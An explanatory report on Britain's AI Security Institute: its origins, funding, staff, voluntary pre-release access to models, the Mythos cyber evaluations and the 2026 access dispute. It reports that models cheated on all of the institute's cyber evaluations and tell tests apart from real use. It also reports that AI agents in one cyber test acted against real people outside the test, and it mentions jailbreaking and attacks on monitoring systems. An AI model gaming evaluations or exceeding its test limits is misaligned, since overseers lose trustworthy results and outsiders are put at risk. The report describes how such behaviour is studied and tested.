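# Copying Britain's AI safety institute: what other countries built and what they lacked

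## What an AI safety institute is and what it means to copy one

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that studies and tests advanced AI models. Britain founded the first, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States also announced its own in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) counted seven jurisdictions that had an institute or something close to one by October 2024. They thought it was perhaps the first model in AI governance that several governments had adopted in a similar form. The bodies treat one another as counterparts, though they differ widely in money, staff and legal powers.

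### What the institutes test

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was one in September 2026, when the leading models of 2023 no longer qualified. Because the boundary moves, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines the frontier by capability and sets no threshold of size or computing power. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government acknowledged disagreement over the term and also included narrow models, built for a single task, with high potential for harm.

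An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The simplest kind resembles an exam. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the AI Security Institute put more than 280 open-ended biology questions to models and to people with doctorates or equivalent experience. The experts scored 38% on average, and models first beat them in 2024. An uplift study costs more because it compares people who have the model with people who do not. In one, non-experts who used frontier models to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable one, compared with a group that had only the internet. Agent tests give the model tools and a goal. The AI Safety Institute (2024) described an early case from METR, a non-profit evaluator, in which an agent was told to steal a volunteer student's login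 details. It researched the student and drafted a plausible email but failed to set up an account to send it from.

Red-teaming means having experts attack a model, usually to find a way past its safety rules (a "jailbreak"). For some categories of malicious request, the UK institute's red team needed forty times as much effort to jailbreak one model as to jailbreak another released six months earlier. The team still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

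Pre-deployment access is permission to test a model before its developer releases it. The UK institute tested GPT-6 Astra before release. In the same weeks, Anthropic declined to submit its Mythos 5.1 model, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Depending on the access granted, a tester may only be able to send questions to the finished product, or may be able to look inside the model and try a version without its safety training.

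### Why a government would test models itself

In 2023 the UK government gave three reasons for setting up an AI safety institute. First, companies tested their own models to no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. Second, ministers could not make good policy on a technology that the state did not understand. Third, national security tests need very sensitive knowledge. To judge whether a model would help someone make a chemical weapon, for example, the tester has to know which steps are hard.

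The hardest argument to answer is that a government can use classified expertise in its tests. A non-profit such as METR can be independent of the developer and publish its findings, but it cannot draw on that expertise. Araujo and colleagues also suggest that companies are more willing to give a government access to their models, because refusing may lead to stricter rules.

There is some evidence that testing before release changes what companies do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They do not attribute those tests to governments, so this is stronger evidence for early testing in general than for testing by a state body. They also warn that reliable testing has become harder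 because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The institute has never offered a pass mark, does not declare any model "safe", and takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release.

### Which bodies count

Araujo and colleagues use the term "first wave" only for technical bodies inside government that have a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Evaluations are the core of their work, but they also do research, help develop standards, and cooperate with industry and other governments. The definition excludes large bureaucracies and offices responsible for everything to do with AI. In October 2024, three bodies met the definition.

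| Body | What decided the matter | Classification by Araujo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Tests models; safety mandate; no powers | First wave |
| US centre (then the US AI Safety Institute) | Plans for tests and standards; safety mandate; no powers | First wave |
| Japan's institute | Examines evaluation methods and drafts standards; no powers | First wave |
| EU AI Office | Regulates the whole EU market for AI, with one unit for safety | Contemporary but distinct |
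| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | Existing body turned towards safety; too little information | Possibly similar |
| Canadian institute | Similar on paper; no public news of its work yet | Possibly similar |
| France's AI Evaluation Center | Evaluations, with innovation as a priority beside safety | Possibly the start of a different trend |

South Korea's institute opened too late for this list. France has since created INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) dates INESIA to 2025.

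The definition sorts bodies by mandate and legal design and is a poor guide to their strength. Japan's institute qualified even though it had announced that it would do no research and development of its own. Of the three, only the UK institute had by then published substantial work on concrete evaluations.

Several older kinds of organisation do work similar to that of an AI safety institute. A regulator can oblige a company to act and punish it for refusing. The EU AI Office, for example, can request information from developers and impose sanctions under the EU's AI Act (Variengien and Martinet, *AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). A standards body writes the procedures by which others measure or manage a product, and the US centre is part of one, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A research funder pays others to do research, as Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency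 does through its Safeguarded AI programme. A private evaluator runs much the same tests as an institute, but without the authority of a state. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists one such evaluation, which METR carried out on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026. These roles overlap in practice, since the UK institute also gives research grants and the US centre has drafted guidelines for industry.

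### The parts of the British model

After a year of work, the UK's AI Security Institute wrote that "there was no playbook for what an AI Safety Institute should be". The arrangement its founders chose has six parts, and another government could adopt some of them without the rest.

The AI Security Institute's first key feature is its in-house technical staff of more than 100 researchers and engineers, under leaders who previously ran teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. It also has high-level political backing. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, and in July 2026 the government moved the institute from the science ministry to the Cabinet Office, as the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* sets out.

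Exemptions from normal hiring and pay rules allow the institute to compete for technical staff. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) puts base pay for senior technical posts at $126,000 to $175,000 in the UK institute and $52,000 to $109,000 in the EU AI Office. Starting pay for policy staff is, if anything, slightly lower in the UK institute than in the EU office, so the pay premium is specific to technical work.

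Links to the security services bring in knowledge that researchers from industry lack. In the founding paper, the government promised the institute would draw on the defence and national security community. The institute's interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

The remaining two parts are voluntary access to models and the absence of any power to compel companies. A government can copy the lack of powers by not legislating, but that doesn't secure access. Access depends on a few companies, most of them American, and they may not give a new institute what they gave Britain's.

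### Name, form and capacity

Political scientists call it "policy transfer" when one government models an institution on another's. A government that copies an AI safety institute may copy its name, its form or its capacity.

The name "AI safety institute" is easy to adopt, and governments have not kept it consistently. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in 2025. The US government renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June of that year, and by November 2026 had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The EU AI Office and Singapore's Digital Trust Centre have represented their jurisdictions among the institutes without using the name.

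An AI safety institute's form is its legal and administrative design as a technical unit in government, with a safety mandate and no powers. Its capacity is what it can do in practice. The US centre has had the form since 2023, but ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research.

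A wider survey suggests that the American case is not unusual. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries on their readiness to govern frontier AI and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical safety and evaluation. The survey covers each country's arrangements as a whole and is not intended as a ranking. Because it relies on public information, it may underrate a state that tests models in secret. Still, we would expect this pattern if governments find it easier to open an office than to hire people who can test models.

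### Four measures of capacity

Capacity is comparable across countries on four measures: annual budget, technical staff, model access and legal footing.

Budgets need to be compared per year, but early comparisons mixed annual budgets with multi-year totals and set-up funding. Araujo and colleagues, for example, list £100 million until 2030 for Britain, $10 million for 2024/25 for the United States, €46.5 million in set-up funding for the EU AI Office, and C$50 million for Canada with no period given. The British figure looks too low. In 2023 the UK government promised to continue the 2024–25 funding of the institute's predecessor every year for the rest of the decade, subject to need, and the institute now reports £66 million per financial year.

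Technical staff are the researchers and engineers who build and run evaluations. Including policy and administrative staff in the headcount would make an institute that mostly coordinates look more technically capable than it is. The UK institute had about two dozen technical researchers in February 2024. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* put the number at more than 30 in May, and it has since passed 100.

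Model access covers which developers cooperate, whether they do so before release, and how much of the model they make available. Money does not guarantee access. Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute, even though it had reportedly given access to comparable American organisations.

A body's legal footing depends on whether it rests on a statute and, separately, whether it can compel companies to act. The UK institute has no power to compel, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that a proposed Frontier AI Bill, which would make evaluations mandatory, had not passed by early 2026. The US centre had no statute of its own in June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill to put it into law, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A body that is strong on one measure may not be strong on others.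 The EU AI Office has a far stronger legal footing, but it pays its technical staff much less than the UK institute does, and *Regulating AI Agents* finds its plans for obtaining computing power unclear.

### Chronology

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | Britain announces a Foundation Model Taskforce |
| November 2023 | Summit at Bletchley Park; Britain and the United States announce institutes |
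| Early 2024 | Japan sets up its institute; the EU launches its AI Office |
| April 2024 | Canada announces funding for an institute; the UK and US institutes agree to test models jointly |
| May 2024 | Singapore designates its Digital Trust Centre; governments at Seoul agree an international network of institutes (the Network) |
| November 2024 | The Network first meets, in San Francisco; Canada and South Korea open institutes |
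| Early 2025 | France creates INESIA; summit in Paris; Britain renames its institute |
| June 2025 | The United States renames its institute |
| By February 2026 | The Network adopts a new name |
| May 2026 | The UK institute signs an agreement with Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| June 2026 | Britain and Germany issue a joint statement on AI safety; a US House committee advances a bill on the US centre |
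| July 2026 | The UK institute moves to the Cabinet Office |
| September 2026 | Reports emerge that Anthropic has withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute |
| By November 2026 | The United States renames its centre a second time |

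## Britain's start-up inside a ministry and its precedents

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the institute at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but it had already been working for months as a taskforce, which the government had announced in April. The institute kept the taskforce's chair and researchers, and the promises of model access it had received. Much of what other countries have since tried to copy dates from the taskforce period.

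### From taskforce to institute

The government gave the Foundation Model Taskforce £100 million at its launch, according to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many uses. At first, ministers wanted the Taskforce to strengthen Britain's own capability in these models and find uses for them in public services, as well as to make them safe. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, joined as chair in June, and its work soon focused mainly on safety. On 7 September the body became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) described its mission as building a research team that could evaluate risk at the frontier of AI.

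The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a Downing Street meeting between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They met in May 2023, a month after the government announced the Taskforce, so the meeting may explain the turn towards safety but not why the Taskforce was created.

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October. In its second progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) presented the institute as a longer-term home for the same work. The research team and its chair moved to the institute, while the work on public services and British AI capability stayed with policy officials in the science ministry. No law created the institute, so its permanence depended on the government's promise.

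Peter Kyle, the science secretary under the next government, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025. In a ministerial statement on the website Parallel Parliament (2025), the government said that the new name reflected what the team had always worked on, and that this work had never centred on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, however, interpreted the change as dropping bias and free speech in favour of cybersecurity and crime.

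The Taskforce's early plans partly support this. In 2023 it recruited Rumman Chowdhury, an expert in evaluating social harms from AI, and arranged for the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to help develop "social evaluations". It also made societal harm one of four themes for its demonstrations at Bletchley. Some of this work continued after the renaming. The AI Security Institute still lists human influence and societal resilience among its research areas, and it has published a large study on how chatbots persuade people in *Science*.

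The renaming also brought new work. In the UK Parliament's *Letter AI Security Institute*, the minister described a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, and told the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The institute was also to work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) criticised the defence connection as a sign that the government was turning towards military and security uses of frontier AI, and warned that the models' own cyber vulnerabilities made such uses a threat to national security.

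In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science ministry and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. Alongside the institute he created an AI Taskforce, responsible for overall AI strategy, growth and the use of AI in public services. The new Taskforce is separate from the 2023 one, though its brief includes the work that the institute had left behind.

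### How the founders put it together

Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the science secretary. Otherwise the Taskforce was an ordinary part of the ministry, with no legal independence. The permanent secretary, the ministry's most senior official, was accountable for the Taskforce's spending. Ministers answered to Parliament, and the Treasury's usual spending controls applied. The official phrase "start-up inside government" describes how fast the Taskforce hired and worked.

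Hogarth did not know Whitehall and joked in his first report that he was still learning to "speak 'civil service'". The government paired him with Ollie Ilott, an official who had run the prime minister's domestic private office and, before that, the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team. The institute has kept this division of labour. *Director AISI*, a June 2026 job advertisement from the AI Security Institute, describes the director and the chief research officer as equal co-leaders, with the director handling policy, national security and operations and the chief research officer handling the science.

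Hiring was the hardest part. Civil service posts normally require open competition, but the institute told the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, that leading AI researchers expect to start work about a week after applying. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that the law lets the Commission exempt an appointment from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. In 2024 the Commission and the institute piloted "class approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of people within agreed limits on the type of role and how it assessed candidates. Candidates still had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews.

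The Commission monitored the results, raised the ministry's allowance for such hires, and later offered the same arrangement to other organisations. Another government could copy this arrangement quite easily if its hiring rules allow exceptions. Class approvals came too late to explain the Taskforce's first recruits, but they help explain how a team of about 30 grew past 100.

The Taskforce acknowledged early on, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." The AI Security Institute has since narrowed the gap a little. Its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* lists a "technical talent allowance" for technical staff on top of their base salary. The maximum pay below the senior leadership is £145,000, according to the New York Times. The director's job was advertised in June 2026 at £100,000 to £162,500, so a senior researcher could earn more than a new director.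 Some staff have still turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies.

The institute can sponsor visas and hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts, but security vetting is slower. Not every role requires vetting, but the common levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level at least ten. A researcher arriving from California may be able to start work quickly but have to wait for access to some of the classified knowledge that justifies having a government tester.

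The Taskforce also took on people who kept their other jobs. Yarin Gal became research director while remaining a professor at Oxford, and the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project joined on secondment. By the end of October 2023 the Taskforce had 11 partner organisations, including the non-profits ARC Evals and Apollo Research and the security firm Trail of Bits. These partners let it start technical work before it had a full team.

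Well-known researchers then helped to bring in others. The first advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine learning researcher, and Paul Christiano, who had led language model alignment at OpenAI. Jade Leung joined from OpenAI in October 2023, and Geoffrey Irving, who had led teams in the industry, became a research director. Hogarth wrote that researchers outside the government had been urging people they knew to join. As chair, he was recruiting at the time and had an interest in saying so, but the team did grow quickly.

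| Date | What the body published about its team |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | One frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience |
| September 2023 | 50 years of combined experience |
| October 2023 | 150 years of combined experience |
| February 2024 | 23 new researchers since October |
| May 2024 | More than 30 technical researchers |
| June 2026 | More than 100 technical staff; about 200 staff in all |

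The early figures are hard to use because they give combined years of experience, which don't show how many people worked there. Hiring one professor can add more years than hiring several young engineers. The AI Security Institute's *Third progress report*, from February 2024, gave the number of researchers instead.

### The Vaccine Taskforce and other precedents

When the government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce, it named the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020 as the model. The Vaccine Taskforce was part of the business ministry. Its chair, Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who invested in drug companies, reported directly to the prime minister, Boris Johnson. Her team of officials and industry specialists ordered some 350 million doses of seven vaccines, most of them before anyone knew which would work.

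The AI taskforce kept the earlier model of an outside investor as chair, a direct line to Downing Street, a place inside a ministry and a mix of officials and specialists. Ministers already accepted the argument that a small team with political backing could do in months what a department would do in years.

The comparison is weakest on dealings with companies. Bingham was a buyer who could offer manufacturers large orders and money for factories, and she could spread the risk across several vaccines. Hogarth had no orders to offer and needed companies to let his team test their products, even though an unfavourable result could lose them time or sales. The next section covers how the institute obtains models anyway.

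The Vaccine Taskforce also had a job it could finish. Its success was visible in doses delivered, and the government wound it up in 2022. An institute that tests frontier models has to start again with each release, and it can't easily show which harms it prevented. Recruitment is harder too, because it is easier to ask people to leave a well-paid job for a short emergency than for a permanent institution. Bingham stayed for about seven months, while Hogarth was still chair almost three years after he started.

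The Government Digital Service is a looser precedent. The government founded it in 2011 to rebuild its websites, and it hired designers and programmers to build services in-house instead of leaving the work to contractors. The UK institute also prefers to build its own tools and release them early. In the AI Security Institute's fourth progress report, Hogarth wrote that government could keep pace only if it could "ship fast and iterate", and he listed Inspect, the institute's open-source software for running evaluations, as a product. But the Digital Service worked on the government's own websites and, in its early years, had a say over what departments spent on technology. The UK institute studies the products of private companies, most of them foreign, which ministers cannot instruct as they can government departments.

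The Digital Service's history is also relevant to the institute's latest move. Dunlop (2026), in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, points out that the Digital Service struggled to change other departments while it was based in the Cabinet Office. This may be less of a problem for the institute, because testing models does not require other departments to change how they work, although acting on the results sometimes will.

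The data science team at No 10, set up in 2020, put technical specialists next to the prime minister's advisers. The AI taskforce borrowed this principle, and the No 10 team helped it provide computing infrastructure for its first researchers. But the No 10 team analyses information for people inside government, whereas the taskforce depended on the goodwill of the companies it studied.

Like the UK institute, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, relies on specialists from outside the civil service. Its chair, Matt Clifford, was also vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board. ARIA's legal status is very different from the institute's. According to its *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026), ARIA has its own accounts and its own Act of Parliament, passed in 2022. The Act also prevents ministers from dissolving ARIA in its first ten years,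 a protection the institute lacks. ARIA's founders wanted distance from ministers so that it could back projects that might fail. The institute exists to advise ministers, so it needs to be close to them.

### Money, staff and computing power

Published figures for the UK institute's budget range from £66 million a year, the institute's own figure, to about £360 million, mainly because they cover different periods. The science ministry set aside £240 million for the institute in its research budget for 2026–27 to 2029–30, according to its last annual report (DSIT, 2026). The New York Times describes the institute as "backed by" £360 million but gives no period.

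| Figure | Given by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| £100 million | Computer Weekly | Initial funding for the 2023 Taskforce |
| £66 million | AI Security Institute | One financial year |
| £240 million | DSIT | Four financial years from 2026–27 |
| About £360 million | The New York Times | A total, with no period stated |

Spread evenly, the £240 million comes to £60 million a year, slightly less than the institute's own figure. The difference could be running costs outside the research budget, or a small cut. The £360 million could be the £240 million plus about two earlier years at a similar rate, but this is inferred from the arithmetic alone. Actual spending is harder to find because the ministry's 2025–26 spending chart has no separate entry for the institute, which was part of the core department. The chart does list ARIA separately, at £152 million.

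The choice of figure greatly affects international comparisons. The New York Times compares the £360 million, about $480 million, with the $10 million that the US centre was to receive in one year. This makes the British body look 48 times better funded, when its annual budget is only eight or nine times the US centre's.

Staff totals differ for a similar reason. The New York Times reports "roughly 100 employees", which is close to the institute's own figure for technical staff alone. The June 2026 advertisement gives a total of about 200, including policy, operations and national security staff, so about half the organisation does something other than build and run evaluations.

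The institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power, including Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol that the government launched in July 2025. Other researchers also use these national facilities, so their cost does not belong in the institute's budget, but it is a hidden cost for a country that wants to copy the British arrangement. A new institute without a national supercomputer would have to rent computing power or do without the more demanding research.

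Grants make the total harder to establish. The institute's website mentions more than £15 million in grant funding, but according to the June 2026 advertisement, the Alignment Project alone has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams. Outside partners contribute to that programme, so not all of the £27 million is the institute's own money. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) judge the institute highly effective but warn it against becoming a research funder, because that could overstretch its technical staff, whom they regard as its most critical asset.

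### Objections to the arrangement

People who understand frontier models have usually worked for or invested in the companies that make them. Hogarth was an early backer of Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining the government, forgoing a large gain. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was heading for $900 billion by May 2026. The Taskforce also applied the ministry's conflict-of-interest rules and the standard restrictions on the jobs people take after leaving.

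The sale dealt with Hogarth's own holding but not with the wider problem, which is that the institute relies on people who do what some of them call a "tour of duty" and may later want to return to the industry. A similar problem arose at ARIA in 2026, when Clifford took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest and asked when a conflict becomes too serious for recusal to solve. Her letter concerned ARIA, but the question is harder for the UK institute because it deals with only a few leading developers. A senior figure who had to stand aside whenever one of them came up would miss much of the work.

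The institute has outlasted Sunak, which is the reply to a second worry, that it depends on the prime minister of the day. Sunak created it, lent it one of his senior officials and gave its chair direct access to him. After Labour won the 2024 election, Keir Starmer's government kept the institute, renamed it and made its chief technology officer the prime minister's adviser on AI. As prime minister, Andy Burnham then moved it closer to his own office. When its directors wanted to raise something with the government in November 2026, they wrote to him directly (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

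The institute has survived under three prime ministers from two parties, which is good evidence that it was more than one politician's project. But all three wanted to keep it, so its survival is weaker evidence that an institute set up this way is secure. The science ministry lasted little more than three years, even though, according to Dunlop, it had been popular with business and researchers. Dunlop expects its break-up to cause delays and a loss of focus, and notes that the minister for AI now has responsibilities in two departments. Because the institute exists by executive decision, a prime minister who lost interest could close it without a vote in Parliament.

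Staff turnover already extends to the institute's leaders. Ilott was the first director. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Adam Beaumont (2025) wrote as director that he had joined only a few months before. By May 2026 his title was interim director, in June the institute advertised the post, and by November Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were its directors. The careers page now lists Irving and Gal as former leaders. Leung gave up her full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

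Some turnover is to be expected when a government hires people who would never have accepted a permanent civil service career. Some of the experience has also stayed in government. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reports that Ilott now leads the new AI Taskforce, and Leung advises it on security as well as serving as the institute's vice-chair. The effect on the research teams is hard to judge because the ministry in July 2026 and the AI Security Institute in November both gave the number of technical staff as "over 100", which is consistent with either growth or losses. If the well-known researchers who left had attracted others, hiring should become harder, but this would take time to show.

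Critics can also point to weak accountability. The institute hires outside the normal rules, though the Civil Service Commission monitors the exemptions and publishes the senior appointments made under them. It also keeps much of its research private and shares some of it only with selected agencies and companies. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a full account of how to get weapon-making instructions out of a model would help people who want to make weapons. Ministers remain answerable to Parliament, and in her September letter Onwurah asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments by companies were still enough. But MPs have to rely on a minister to find out what the institute spent last year, or what it found and did not publish.

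## How Britain tests unreleased models without a legal power

No British law requires AI companies to give the UK institute their models. Developers voluntarily let it test unreleased models under a political agreement from 2023 and several later partnerships. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs (Hansard, *AI Safety*, 2025). In April 2026 it published results on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it. In September, Anthropic held back a newer version, and the White House asked American companies not to share new models with British testers until US agencies had examined them.

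### From promises to regular testing

In June 2023, Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised Britain early or priority access to their models for research and safety. He did not say which models they would share or how long before release.

On the second day of the Bletchley Park summit that November, a group of governments and the leading companies agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models. According to the AI Safety Institute, the tests would cover harmful capabilities in areas such as national security and effects on society. The agreement stated shared aims and did not oblige any company to submit a particular model.

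Companies were slow to give the institute access to unreleased models. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that they wanted to know more about the tests, including how long they would take. In April, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not let the institute test their newest models before release. The institute had said in February that such testing had begun, but the first technical results it announced, in its May 2024 progress report, came from models that were already public. This fits Politico's account but does not prove that the institute had no access, because it may have kept earlier results private.

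Access had improved by October 2024, when the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* mentioned "several pre-deployment tests". By the end of the year, the institute had published two such tests, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both of which it ran with the US centre.

Since then the institute has added agreements with individual companies. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a December 2025 research memorandum with Google DeepMind and a May 2026 partnership with Microsoft on high-risk capabilities and the testing of safeguards. It describes the work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in the DSIT press release that his company would continue to work closely with it.

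### What the testers receive

The institute cannot test every model. In 2024 it said it chose models by estimated risk, based on the computing power used to train them and how widely available they would be. It depends on the developer for the kind of access each test needs.

Much of the work is finding out what a model can do when someone tries hard to get the most out of it. Testers rewrite their instructions, give the model software tools, or train it further on examples of the task. They may also have to break the safeguards that stop it from answering dangerous questions, because a refusal does not show that the model lacks the knowledge. Testers can do some of this with the released product, but they cannot train a closed model further unless its developer allows it.

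Some companies have given the institute access to more than finished models. In November 2025 it reported on how an early version of Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which the company had not yet released, behaved. By July 2026 one of its teams was also attacking the monitoring systems that frontier companies use internally.

However, The New York Times reports that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how the leading models are trained. This makes some results harder to interpret. If a model solves a difficult problem, for instance, the testers may not know whether it worked out the answer or had seen something similar in training.

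The institute does not disclose the details of its methods, because a developer who knew them could prepare a model for the test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) treats this as a general problem of outside testing. Evaluators need access that developers are reluctant to give, and they also need to keep their questions private. Goodwill alone does not solve the problem, because a company that trusts a tester's motives can still worry about a leak.

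Time also limits the testing. In October 2024 the institute described a pilot system with three levels of testing, in which a worrying result at one level leads to more intensive work at the next.

| Level | What it involves | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests in many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | Tailored work to draw out capabilities, new methods of attack, some expert red-teaming | One to two weeks |
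| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes with uplift studies | Several weeks |

The institute called this system its "ideal end state", and its tools have improved since. But the timings show why an early start matters. A company that shares a model a few days before launch has technically given pre-deployment access, but leaves time for only the lightest tests.

### Who sees the results

The company learns what problems the testers find and has a chance to fix them. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the weaknesses and then report back. His team recently took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking advice. Companies still decide whether and when to release their models.

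The AI Security Institute publishes only some of its results. It leaves out material that is sensitive for national security and the companies' proprietary information. In its review of its first year, the institute said that many results contained sensitive material and that their main use was to inform governments. If there is no published report on a model, readers cannot tell whether the institute didn't test it, found nothing, or found something too dangerous to publish.

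The developer may stay anonymous even when the institute shows its work to outsiders. The New York Times watched the red team get a chatbot to give instructions for making a biological weapon, and agreed for safety reasons not to name the system.

### The Mythos test of April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it feared that people could use the model to find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. The UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing.

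Six days later the AI Security Institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In 2024 the institute had allowed more time than that for even its lightest tests, including checks and reporting, so it probably had the model before the announcement. The evaluation covers two kinds of test. One is a set of separate security puzzles, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. Before April 2025, no model could solve any at that level.

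The other is a simulated attack on a company's network, which the institute built because real attacks require many steps in sequence. The simulation has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos was the first model to complete it, doing so in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across the ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

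Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do something, but not how often it would succeed. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. The institute also limited how much computing each attempt could use, and performance was still improving at the limit, so the result may understate what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

The simulation was also easier than a real attack because it had no defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but could not say for sure how the model would do against well-defended ones. In a second simulation, of an industrial system, Mythos got stuck on the ordinary office computing part, so the simulation did not test its ability to attack industrial equipment.

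A month later the institute tested a newer version. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this version finished the network attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial simulation in three of ten. On its own, the rise from three to six on the network attack could be chance, but no model had completed the industrial simulation before.

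The Mythos test is the best public example of what voluntary access can achieve. Anthropic gave the British government a model that the company considered too dangerous to sell openly, and the institute's results soon gave outsiders a second opinion on the company's claims. The institute could also pair those results with advice on basic protection from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. But access depended on Anthropic's choice, and no other foreign government received the same offer.

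### An accident during testing

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute discovered that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had acted against real people unconnected to the test. The most serious case involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to the institute's report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the agents caused no real-world harm, but the institute treated the incident as serious.

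The follow-up lasted months. The institute strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its tests, and on 1 October it described the changes and the remaining work. Three weeks later it published a separate investigation into why the model had gone beyond its limits. Anthropic also did its own analysis.

Testing dangerous capabilities is risky because testers have to give a model tools and some freedom to use them, and a model that can attack a simulated network may also be able to do damage outside it. A country setting up its own institute would need secure facilities and people to watch the tests, as well as researchers who can design them. An accident also gives developers reason to question whether a government can handle their most capable models safely.

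### The access dispute of 2026

The US government had already shown that it could cut off foreign access. In June 2026 it restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in effect banning foreign users from both, ITPro reports. The Commerce Department was concerned that people could bypass the models' safeguards. After two weeks it let Anthropic supply some trusted American firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), and it later restored wider access.

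Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. It said the model was available to "a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to include more partners in the US and abroad. The Financial Times then reported that the company had not submitted the model to the UK institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes the Cabinet Office as replying only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra in the same week.

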